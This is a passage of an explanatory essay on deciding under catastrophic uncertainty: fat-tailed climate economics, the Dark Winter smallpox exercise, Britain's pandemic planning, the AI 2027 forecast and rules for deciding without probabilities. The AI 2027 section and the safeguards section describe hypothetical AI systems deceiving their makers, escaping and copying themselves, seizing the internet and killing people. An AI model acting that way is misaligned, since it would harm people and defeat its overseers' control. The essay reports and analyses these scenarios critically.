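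An ordinary financial loss shows the same problem without any assumptions about utility. Suppose that a certain kind of disaster always costs at least $1 million, and that its losses follow a power law with an α of 0.5. The chance that a loss exceeds x million dollars is then 1/√x. With no upper limit, the mean loss is infinite. If we count every loss above H million dollars as exactly H, the mean in millions of dollars is

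1 + ∫₁ᴴ x^(−0.5) dx = 2√H − 1.

The mean is $199 million with a cap of $10 billion (H = 10,000) and $1,999 million with a cap of $1 trillion (H = 1,000,000). Raising the cap affects only the 1 disaster in 100 that would cost more than $10 billion, and half of all disasters still cost less than $4 million. But a precaution that costs $500 million for each disaster it prevents costs more than the average loss under the first cap and about a quarter of it under the second.

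The cap would hardly matter with a thinner tail. If α is 2, the mean is 2 − 1/H, which is almost exactly $2 million under either cap. The value of civilization has no natural limit, unlike the size of an epidemic, which cannot exceed the world's population.

### Does the theorem apply to climate change?

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In his 2010 paper, he stressed that marginal utility must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that the tail of consumption must be fat enough. He considered the first condition unrealistic. Suppose we could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. A society whose marginal utility rose without limit would pay even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000, which no real society would do.

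To test the second condition, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail of their distribution followed a power law with an exponent of about 4.2. For falls of more than 70 percent, the exponent was about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75. Expected marginal utility is infinite if η is at least as large as the exponent. (Nordhaus puts the threshold one higher, apparently because he mixes two definitions of the exponent.) It is therefore finite on both estimates if η is 2, but only on the first if η is 3. Economists commonly use values from 1.5 to 4, so this evidence is less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests. It also comes from single countries that could trade with the rest of the world, and a global collapse would be different.

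Nordhaus also tried to put a ceiling on climate sensitivity, using the Antarctic ice record. Temperature and carbon dioxide have risen and fallen together over the past 400,000 years, in a ratio that implies about 11°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. That figure is too high because part of the link comes from warming releasing carbon dioxide, so Nordhaus would cut off the distribution at around 12°C. However, his ceiling covers only the warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide. It doesn't limit how much extra carbon the warming might release, which Weitzman included to arrive at 20°C.

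Weitzman replies that such limits remove the infinity but leave a large number that depends on exactly where someone cut the tail, as the jump from 33 to 83 percent illustrates. Nordhaus seems right that the infinity comes from an implausible assumption about utility. Weitzman also seems right that, even with a more plausible assumption, the most important number still depends on the analyst's judgment.

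The economist Robert Pindyck accepts that a limit is necessary and shows that it can reverse the usual conclusion about fat tails. His 2010 paper, *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 10°C is 4.1 percent under the fat-tailed distribution and 0.7 percent under the thin-tailed one. Pindyck assumes that warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, and that marginal utility stops rising at some level of warming. The table applies his formulas with an η of 2. A value of 10 in the table means that an extra unit of consumption is worth, on average, ten times what it would be worth without warming.

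| Warming at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

If marginal utility stops rising at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution makes the stronger case for cutting emissions because it gives more probability to moderate warming, with a 36 percent chance of at least 2°C compared with 23 percent for the fat-tailed distribution. Pindyck concludes that a fat tail is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a strict policy. If there is a real chance of a catastrophe that we can do something about, we should act, whatever the exact shape of the distribution.

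Pindyck's own earlier estimates were far below Weitzman's 83 percent. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (2009), he fitted thin-tailed curves to published estimates of warming and its economic effects, and found that people would generally give up less than 2 percent of consumption to limit warming. Most of the gap comes from what each economist assumed about the worst outcomes, although the two figures are for different risks.

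Pindyck also points out that climate change is not the only possible catastrophe. If there were 12 of them, and society would pay 10 percent of its income to avoid each one on its own, the total would be 120 percent of income, so the amount for each has to fall when we consider them together. Weitzman knew that his theorem might cover perhaps half a dozen other dangers, including pandemics and runaway computer systems. He thought climate change was the most worrying, but admitted that this judgment might be "little more than raw intuition".

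### What a policy can change

The theorem concerns the value of one small, guaranteed addition to future consumption. Nordhaus notes that it includes no policy. If nothing could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, for example, those strikes would not affect the choice among asteroid policies. Other critics showed that even if the first guaranteed dollar is infinitely valuable, the best total amount to set aside is finite, because any guaranteed amount keeps future consumption from falling to zero.

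Millner replies that no climate policy can offer that guarantee, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long. Suppose that the probability density of warming T shrinks like 1/T^g for large T (this g is not the feedback strength above), and that consumption shrinks like 1/T^γ. Expected utility is then finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

A well-known model of climate feedbacks gives a g of 2, and Nordhaus's model of the economy has a γ of 2. With those values, η has to be below 1.5 to avoid the infinity, but Nordhaus uses 2. If g stays at 2 however much we spend on cutting emissions, the infinity appears under every policy.

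Physics may offer a way to avoid the infinite result. The higher the climate sensitivity, the longer the warming takes to arrive, so the temperature at any given date could be bounded even if its final level is not. Millner accepts this, but he doubts that it is enough to justify the standard calculations, in which consumption stays above zero at any temperature, even the boiling point of blood. If consumption reaches zero at a temperature that the world has any chance of reaching, the result is infinite again.

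He finds the objection to the utility function more convincing. Other functions give finite answers, but someone still has to decide how bad the end of civilization would be. Asking the public may not settle this, because Millner shows that the combined value for society of avoiding a catastrophe can be infinite even if every individual's value is finite. A tiny minority of extremely cautious people may then determine the result.

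### Made-up damage functions

A cost-benefit calculation requires an estimate of the damage extreme warming would do, as well as its probability. Economists usually take the damage estimate from an integrated assessment model, which links a simple climate model to a model of the economy. Governments have used such models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The part of the model that converts warming into lost output is called the damage function.

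Pindyck (2013) argues in *Climate Change Policy* that most damage functions are "completely made up". No economic theory specifies their shape, and nobody has observed an economy in the decades after 5°C of warming. Modelers typically choose numbers that give a loss of a few percent of output at 2 to 4°C, then extrapolate to higher temperatures. Nordhaus supported his choice by citing an IPCC range of 1 to 5 percent for losses at 4°C. According to Pindyck, the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of the same kind of model.

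The choice of formula matters little at low temperatures but a great deal at high ones. The table shows three simplified versions of functions that Weitzman and Pindyck discuss. In each, the constant a is set so that the loss at 3°C is 3 percent.

| Warming (T) | 1/(1 + aT²) | e^(−aT²) | 1/(1 + aT³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 5°C | 8% | 8% | 13% |
| 10°C | 26% | 29% | 53% |
| 20°C | 58% | 74% | 90% |

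All three damage functions give similar losses at temperatures where there is a rough consensus. At 10°C, the loss is a quarter of the world's output if the chosen exponent is 2, and more than half if it is 3. For comparison, the world was about 5°C colder during the last ice age.

Later statistical work has not settled the matter. Most earlier studies related a country's growth to its own weather. *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damages of severe warming* (Timothy Neal, Ben Newell and Andy Pitman, 2025) added weather in the rest of the world. A country with a failed harvest can usually import food, but perhaps not if harvests fail everywhere at once. In a scenario with very high emissions, this change raised the average projected loss of world output in 2100 from 11 to 40 percent.

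In December 2025, *Nature* retracted a prominent 2024 study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz. Critics had found that removing Uzbekistan, whose data were faulty, reduced the projected loss in 2100 from 62 to 23 percent. These studies do use evidence, but they extrapolate from small changes in weather, and their results still vary by a factor of two or more depending on seemingly minor choices.

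### Asking experts about the catastrophe itself

Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, proposes doing without the large models. He would ask economists and climate scientists how likely climate change is to cause a catastrophic fall in output, whatever the route. In his example, the possible falls 50 years from now are 10, 30 and 50 percent, with probabilities of 20, 10 and 5 percent. The expected loss is

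0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.5% of output.

Converting this loss to today's value and dividing it by the emission cuts that would prevent it gives an estimate of the social cost of carbon. Pindyck compares the exercise to Cold War studies of nuclear war, which also had to rely on plausible guesses but still helped governments judge arms control agreements.

The method is easy to follow, and anyone who disagrees with a number can change it. It also puts a limit on the worst case, though a less visible limit than Weitzman's. No loss can exceed 100 percent of output, and a lost dollar counts the same however poor people have become, so adding a 1 percent chance of losing all output would raise the expected loss only from 7.5 to 8.5 percent. Under Weitzman's assumptions, that 1 percent chance could outweigh everything else.

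As with forecasts of human extinction, no one can check the experts' probabilities. Pindyck requires only that the numbers be acceptable to a range of experts, and he acknowledges that some of these experts may get their opinions from the models he rejects.

He also sets out the defenders' case for the models, with Gilbert Metcalf, James Stock and John Weyant in mind. They can argue that every model simplifies, and that interactions between the climate and the economy are hard to follow without one. They can also argue that if the parameters are uncertain, modelers can assign probabilities to them and use Monte Carlo simulation, and that since experts must have some model in their heads, it is better to write it down.

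Pindyck agrees that models are useful for teaching and organizing ideas, but he objects to using them for precise policy advice because they make guesses look scientific. Simulation cannot make up for an arbitrary formula and arbitrary probabilities, and it can also miss the rare, extreme losses in the tail. In the example of the capped loss, half of the $1,999 million mean comes from the 1 disaster in 1,000 that reaches the $1 trillion cap. A simulation of 100 disasters would have a 90 percent chance of including no disaster that large.

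Finally, and more convincingly, the defenders argue that critics could show how much depends on Nordhaus's damage function because he had published it. An expert who answers "5 percent" without giving a reason offers much less to criticize.

For ordinary levels of warming, the choice between models and experts may matter less than the discount rate, which sets how much less a loss counts for each year it lies in the future. At 5 percent a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as 76 cents today, and at 1 percent it counts as $37. Nordhaus estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 a ton, while the Stern Review, a 2007 report for the British government, implied a figure over $200. Pindyck attributes most of the difference to their discount rates.

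Pindyck does not want governments to wait for better numbers. He compares cutting emissions to buying insurance, and sees a case for starting with a carbon tax at the US government's estimate, which was $33 a ton at the time, and adjusting it as evidence comes in. Emissions are harder to reverse than a tax. Weitzman roughly estimates that about 35 percent of the carbon dioxide we add to the atmosphere is still there after a century, and about 20 percent after a thousand years.

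## What can a hypothetical scenario show, and how can it mislead?

Pindyck would ask experts how likely a catastrophe is, however it comes about, while a scenario describes in detail one way it could happen. The detail helps people find weak points in their defenses, but it can also make that sequence of events seem more likely than it is.

### What a story can establish

In an exercise called Dark Winter on June 22 and 23, 2001, current and former senior officials acted as the US National Security Council during an imaginary smallpox attack. In the scenario, terrorists released the virus in three shopping malls. Near the end, 13 days after the first reports, 16,000 people had fallen ill, 1,000 had died and the vaccine had run out, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002).

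The exercise laid out a coherent sequence of events from a small release of virus to a national crisis, and it showed the players which defenses would fail. They had 12 million doses of vaccine for a country of about 285 million people. The players also disagreed about who should have authority. The governor of Oklahoma, playing himself, told the council that governors would not let it turn their states into "leper colonies", while another player wanted the president to take control of the National Guard.

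These findings are useful however likely an attack is. If state and federal officials both think they are in charge, they should resolve that before any emergency, including a hurricane.

But a coherent story shows only that an event is possible, and a story about winning the lottery can be just as coherent. Repeating the exercise would not show how often terrorists attack. If the organizers ran it 100 times and the vaccine ran out in 90, they would learn only how often it runs out after an attack, under their assumptions.

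People also learn little about other catastrophes from a single scenario. Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026) lists several AI catastrophes that researchers discuss, including nuclear war, an engineered disease and a swarm of AI agents that takes over the internet. Keeping AI away from the systems that launch nuclear weapons would not stop someone from using it to design a virus. Officials who had studied only the nuclear scenario might wrongly believe they had dealt with the danger from AI.

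### Five likely steps

Suppose that a story has five steps, and that each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.328,

or about 33 percent. A reader who finds every step likely may expect the ending, although the story is twice as likely to break down somewhere along the way. The result is also sensitive to small changes. It rises to 59 percent if each step has a 90 percent chance, and falls to 17 percent if each has a 70 percent chance, and few people could say which of these figures is right for an event without precedent.

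Taking the 33 percent as the probability of the ending would be just as wrong, because other routes may lead there. If a catastrophe can happen by ten routes, each with a 3 percent chance, and no two can happen together, its probability is 30 percent. Someone who dismisses each route as improbable could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

### Why detail is convincing

Adding a detail to a story can never make the whole story more probable, because the detail is one more thing that has to be true. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people often judge the more detailed story to be more probable. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 Canadian students about events in the following year. Half the students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the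 chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2 percent for the flood and 3.1 percent for the earthquake and flood together.

Experts did no better on a similar test at a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension at 0.47 percent, more than three times as high, although the combination had to be less likely than the suspension alone.

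Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nobody in the first group could have taken it to mean a suspension without an invasion. A more charitable explanation is that the first group hadn't thought of Poland, and the second group learned of the possibility from the longer question. If so, 0.14 percent was too low, and the story corrected a failure of imagination. The two averages don't show whether this happened or whether the story simply made the second group too confident.

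Another experiment counts against the charitable explanation, because everyone in it saw both statements. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second cannot be more likely than the first, but 58 percent chose it. When the question paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29 percent made the mistake. The link between age and heart disease seems to have made the combination persuasive.

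Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several crimes he might have committed by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it as likelier than his being a drug addict. That rose to 50 percent when the option added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, even though the added motive rules out killings for revenge or in self-defense.

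The effect has limits. People did not make the mistake when the added detail contradicted the rest of the description, and fewer made it when asked for a count instead of a percentage. In one version of the health survey question, 65 percent of students gave the combination a higher percentage than heart attacks alone. When the question was how many men out of 100 fit each description, the share fell to 25 percent. So people can avoid the error, particularly when they can picture one group inside another, but a long story about a unique catastrophe gives them no such groups to picture.

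Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's record did not differ. Explaining the imagined result had no additional effect in either experiment.

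Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) found that people who tried to imagine a disease with vague, hard-to-picture symptoms thought themselves less likely to catch it. The same effect may influence how people judge the risk from AI. Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios" in which AI ends humanity. That difficulty may only show that the danger is hard to picture, but some readers will take it as evidence against the danger.

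Most of these experiments used students and brief descriptions, so they do not show how far a two-day exercise with news videos and pictures of smallpox victims would shift an official's beliefs.

### The number behind Dark Winter

Dark Winter assumed that the attack infected 3,000 people and that each patient would infect 10 more. The players heard that in the worst case, with no new vaccine and no broad measures to contain the disease, 3 million people could fall ill and 1 million could die.

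The assumed rate affects the result of such a calculation more than anything else does. The table starts with 3,000 patients and shows the new cases in each later generation if nobody isolates patients or vaccinates their contacts. One generation takes two to three weeks.

| People each patient infects | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
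| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

Later that year, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published their own model in *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (2001). They used a rate of 3 and noted that even this was higher than most historical averages. In their model, doubling the rate raised the number of cases after a year more than a hundredfold.

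J. Michael Lane, who had directed the CDC's smallpox eradication program, made a similar criticism in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*. He said patients rarely infected more than two or three people, partly because most were too ill to leave their beds by the time they became infectious. He called the assumption that nobody would effectively isolate the sick "totally unrealistic".

A later review largely supports him. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) examined 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945. The first patients in an outbreak infected a median of two people each, and in about half of the outbreaks they infected one or none. The typical outbreak had four cases and one death.

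But the range was 0 to 38, and the median was 12 for outbreaks that spread mainly inside hospitals. Most people in those countries had also been vaccinated as children, whereas the designers of Dark Winter assumed that only a fifth of Americans still had some immunity. HealthDay reported another team's estimate that the first patients in a modern outbreak might infect up to 12 people each, and later ones about six once the authorities recognized the disease. A rate of 10 therefore seems defensible for the first generation of an outbreak that nobody has noticed, but it is much harder to defend for several generations after the whole country knows.

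*Dark Winter* (2001) was an exercise by the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense. Its designers had studied 34 European outbreaks. According to Lakoff's *Unprepared*, they modeled the exercise on a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia because its transmission rate would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely. No decision open to the players could have prevented disaster. That is a reasonable way to test a government under strain, and the organizers wrote in their published account that they did not intend their assumptions as "definitive mathematical predictors". But in the script, an official tells the president that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others, without mentioning that most outbreaks were far smaller.

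The lower rates weaken the forecast of a million deaths, but not the finding about disputed authority. A later exercise, Atlantic Storm, used a rate of only 3. Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* reports that a similar conflict arose in it, this time between countries with vaccine and countries without it.

### Did the exercise change policy?

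In December 2002, President George W. Bush announced a plan to offer smallpox vaccine to about 500,000 health workers, then to as many as 10 million emergency workers, and finally to members of the public who insisted on it. People involved in the decision knew about Dark Winter. According to Pitt Med, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing soon after September 11. He reportedly favored widespread vaccination. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld mentioned the exercise several times. Sam Nunn, the former senator who had played the president, told Congress that emergency workers needed the vaccine before an attack.

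This shows that officials knew the story, but not that it changed their minds. Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, called the briefing dramatic but said "we were well on this road already", as quoted in The Nation's *Germ Boys and Yes Men*. The exercise's script mentions a government order for 40 million new doses, so efforts to rebuild the stockpile had begun before the exercise took place. Jerome Hauer, who took part in the exercise and later ran the federal office for public health emergencies, opposed mass vaccination.

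The policy also had other strong influences. Someone had mailed anthrax to several Americans in autumn 2001, and the government was preparing for war in Iraq, which it suspected of having smallpox. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) found little information about how the most senior officials reached their decision. Dark Winter probably made the threat more vivid to them, but the public record does not show that the policy would have been different without it.

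The government's vaccine advisers wanted a calculable risk assessment but never got one. Their chairman said of the chance of an attack, "We obviously can't put a number on that". In June 2002, they favored vaccinating up to 20,000 people. In October, they raised the number to 500,000, roughly 100 people for each of the country's 5,100 acute-care hospitals. The increase reflected doubts that hospitals would agree to specialize in smallpox or that patients would go to the ones that did, not new evidence about the threat.

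By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 people had received the vaccine. The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* attributes this partly to the government's failure to explain why it had chosen smallpox and why vaccination was urgent. Health workers knew the vaccine carried risks, but nobody had given them evidence of the benefit. The program also caused harm that no smallpox scenario would reveal. In a March 2003 survey, 79 percent of local health agencies said it had hurt their other preparations for bioterrorism, and some delayed childhood immunizations.

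### Britain's influenza plan

British officials had the opposite problem in 2020, when a catastrophe did occur but differed from the scenario they had planned for. Their main pandemic plan, from 2011, was for influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that the government virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy once the Covid-19 pandemic began.

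UK officials had imagined a pandemic that killed more people than COVID-19 did, but only one caused by influenza. The 2017 edition of the National Risk Register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza, about three times the number of deaths involving COVID-19 in the UK by the end of 2023. Its estimate for an outbreak of any other new infectious disease was at most about 100 deaths.

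The choice of influenza also shaped the response. Planners assumed that they could not stop a new flu virus from spreading, so they prepared to treat the sick and manage the dead. The inquiry criticized them for focusing on the effects of a pandemic instead of preventing its spread. They had no adequate plan for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and had given little thought to the economic and social costs of a lockdown.

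Officials did consider a contrasting scenario in February 2016. Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but its lessons did not change the main plan. Exercise Cygnus, a much larger influenza exercise that October, found that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. By June 2020, officials had completed only 8 of its 22 recommendations, partly because they had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

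The influenza planning still helped with COVID-19. Officials based the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in March 2020, on emergency legislation they had drafted for a flu pandemic. They also had a stockpile of protective equipment, although it lacked gowns. Both were useful because the two diseases created some of the same needs. The plan failed most where the diseases called for different responses.

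### *AI 2027*

Dark Winter and the influenza plan were tools for preparation. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, was also meant to be an accurate forecast. It presents its story as a best guess, though not a recommendation, and draws on trends in AI, about 25 tabletop exercises and Kokotajlo's experience as a researcher at OpenAI.

The story follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, month by month. In March 2027, its AI becomes better at programming than any human. The company uses it to speed up AI research and has a superintelligent system by the end of the year. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and replaces the system with one it can understand, and a small group of people stays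 in control.

Both endings assume very fast progress in 2027, so they explore two responses to the same forecast. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for the decisive advances, but that did not mean they thought it more than 50% likely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was already 2028 when the story came out, and some of the others expected a longer wait. Readers could easily miss this uncertainty because the story gives a month for each event and tells it as fact.

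In June 2025, titotal published a long criticism of the supporting model. The model uses the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. One version assumes that each doubling of this length takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

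AI can therefore complete tasks of any length after 45 months, whatever it can do today. If it starts with one-hour tasks, it reaches tasks that take a month of full-time work in about 24 months. If it starts with one-second tasks, it takes about 39 months. With a steady doubling time of 4.5 months, it would take 33 and 86 months. The accelerating curve makes the forecast depend much less on what AI can do now and much more on the assumption that the doubling time will keep shrinking.

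Defenders can answer that people don't have a fixed limit on the length of their projects, so a sufficiently capable AI might not have one either. That makes an accelerating curve reasonable at some point, but it doesn't establish that the acceleration has begun or that 10 percent is the right figure. Because the *AI 2027* team had published its model, titotal could find faults in it as an outsider, and the team accepted some of the corrections.

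In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the story and gave a date of around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. In the team's new model, released that December, the full automation of programming came about three years later than in the old one. When the team graded the story's predictions for 2025, they found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. In the story, coding agents scored 85 percent on a standard programming test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025, but the best real agents scored about 75 percent that August. By April 2026, after faster progress, the team had moved their dates earlier again.

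Some events have come close to the story's timeline or happened earlier. In the January 2027 chapter, OpenBrain's safety team finds that its AI might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. According to Claims Journal, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that large groups of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within months, through a network of infected computers. His warning is only a forecast, but it puts a comparable ability at about the same date. In the story, public alarm doesn't force a decision about slowing down until October 2027, whereas the same article reports that several AI executives had endorsed slowing down by the autumn of 2026.

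As of December 2026, nobody can check the story's boldest claims, because they concern 2027 and later. If its predictions so far match events, that would raise confidence in its account of how quickly AI improves. It would be much weaker evidence about whether an AI would deceive its makers, whether they would notice, or whether it would kill people, because those steps come later in the story and accuracy about programming tests is not evidence for them.

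### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to publish the assumptions and show what happens when they change. The organizers of Dark Winter could have told the players what would happen if each patient infected three people instead of ten. Any shortages that remained at the lower rate would have made a stronger case for action. Different modelers should also model the same scenario, since *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics* notes that smallpox models built on different assumptions had widely different policy implications.

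The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the British government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. The scenarios need to differ in how the harm happens, not just in how many people die. Planners given ten versions of an influenza pandemic would still not have planned for large-scale contact tracing. For AI, a set might include a criminal using a system that works as intended, a system escaping its developer's control, and many systems failing because they share a fault. A precaution that helps in all three scenarios is a safer choice than one that helps only in the most vivid.

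Exercise Alice shows that once a second scenario has been written, someone has to be responsible for changing the plan and for reporting publicly whether it has changed. The inquiry also recommended that outside "red teams" challenge the government's assumptions, and that a national pandemic exercise be held at least every three years.

If officials want a probability, they should ask for it separately. Experts can estimate the chance that the outcome happens by any route before they read the story, and again after they have read it and listed other routes and ways the story could fail. A large change is a reason to ask what they learned. It may be justified if they can name a route they had overlooked, but it probably isn't if they can say only that the danger now feels more real.

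## How can a decision be made when the probability is unknown?

Experts who give a probability separately from the story may still disagree by a factor of 100. A government can sometimes decide anyway, because it only has to know whether the probability is high enough for a precaution to be worth its cost.

Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion a year and halves the annual chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. These invented numbers are enough to compare the main ways of deciding.

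### The break-even probability

If p is the annual probability of the catastrophe without the precaution, the precaution prevents an expected loss of p × $100 trillion × 0.5 each year. The break-even probability is the value of p at which this benefit equals the cost:

p = cost ÷ (loss × proportional reduction) = $10 billion ÷ ($100 trillion × 0.5) = 1/5,000.

The exact probability matters only if the plausible range includes 1 in 5,000 a year, where the expected loss prevented equals the precaution's $10 billion cost. If experts' estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the precaution prevents an expected loss of at least $50 billion a year, so the government should buy it without waiting for them to agree. If the estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, it prevents an expected loss of at most $5 billion a year and isn't worth buying.

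Some real disagreements about probability may not change the decision. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite Martin Hellman's estimate of a 0.02 to 0.5 percent annual risk that a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 leads to war between the United States and Russia. The top of this range is 25 times the bottom. But if $10 billion a year could halve the risk, and the war would cost $100 trillion, the precaution would break even at the bottom of the range, 1 in 5,000, and more than break even anywhere above it.

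Sunstein applies the same reasoning to a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is worth adopting even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits lie. The reasoning fails for a new technology whose costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion.

The decision about the $10 billion precaution is hard when the probability lies in a range such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Better evidence could change the choice here, and we can calculate what that evidence would be worth. Suppose the two ends of the range are the only possibilities and are equally likely. The table shows the expected cost per year, including the price of the precaution.

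| Annual probability | Doing nothing | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $60 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Average | $50.5 billion | $35.25 billion |

Without more evidence, the government should buy the precaution, at an expected cost of $35.25 billion. If it could find out beforehand which probability was right, it would buy the precaution only in the first case. Its expected cost would then be the average of $60 billion and $1 billion, or $30.5 billion, so perfect evidence is worth up to $4.75 billion a year. Evidence that only moved the estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would be worth nothing for this decision, because the government would buy the precaution either way.

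A quiet century would not provide that evidence, but researchers may be able to learn more about the other numbers in the formula, such as how much of the risk the precaution removes. A trial can show whether a new kind of mask stops a virus, for example, even though no trial can measure the chance of an engineered pandemic. If the precaution removes only 5 percent of the risk, the break-even probability rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500.

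### Choosing when the range is too wide

If nobody can narrow the range, a decision-maker can still choose a subjective probability and minimize the expected cost. As the table shows, this favors the precaution when both ends of the range get equal weight. But those weights cannot be tested against any record, and the highest probabilities dominate the average. Someone who is 99 percent sure that there is no danger, but allows a 1 percent chance that the annual risk is 1 in 50, has an average estimate of 1 in 5,000, which is the break-even probability.

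*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) defends this approach by arguing that officials have to choose and that every choice implies a probability. But it also warns that a tiny, uncertain chance of preventing extinction can outweigh a program that is almost certain to save thousands of lives. It recommends giving less weight to very uncertain estimates and asking officials for a convincing argument in words as well as a number.

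Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires no probabilities. If the government does nothing, the worst outcome is a loss of $100 trillion. If it buys the precaution, the worst outcome is that the catastrophe happens anyway, for a total loss of $100.01 trillion. So maximin, which people associate with caution, favors doing nothing even if the annual chance of catastrophe is one in two.

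Phillips-Robins raises a similar problem with pandemics, where many policies lower the risk but none removes it. Maximin then does not help us choose among them. If the precaution in our example did remove the risk, maximin would favor it at any price below $100 trillion, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion.

Minimax regret is another rule that needs no probabilities. Regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result the government could have achieved in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret.

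| What would happen | Regret after doing nothing | Regret after buying the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | None | $10 billion |
| A catastrophe that the precaution prevents | $99.99 trillion | None |
| A catastrophe that it does not prevent | None | $10 billion |

The largest regret is $99.99 trillion for doing nothing and $10 billion for the precaution, so minimax regret favors the precaution. It would favor the precaution at any price below $50 trillion, however unlikely the catastrophe.

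A stranger weakness is that adding a third option can also reverse the rule's ranking of the first two. Suppose that a different precaution, also costing $10 billion, would stop exactly the catastrophes that the original one misses, and the government can buy only one. If it buys the original and the other kind of catastrophe happens, it loses $100.01 trillion when it could have lost $10 billion, so its regret is $100 trillion. The largest regret from doing nothing is still $99.99 trillion. Under the rule, the government should now do nothing, although the original precaution works as well as before.

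In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule called maxmin expected utility, which uses a range of probabilities. For each option, we calculate the expected result at every probability in the range and keep the worst one. We then choose the option whose worst expected result is best. In our example, treating money as utility, both options do worst at a probability of 1 in 1,000. At that probability, the expected cost is $100 billion for doing nothing and $60 billion for the precaution, so the rule favors the precaution.

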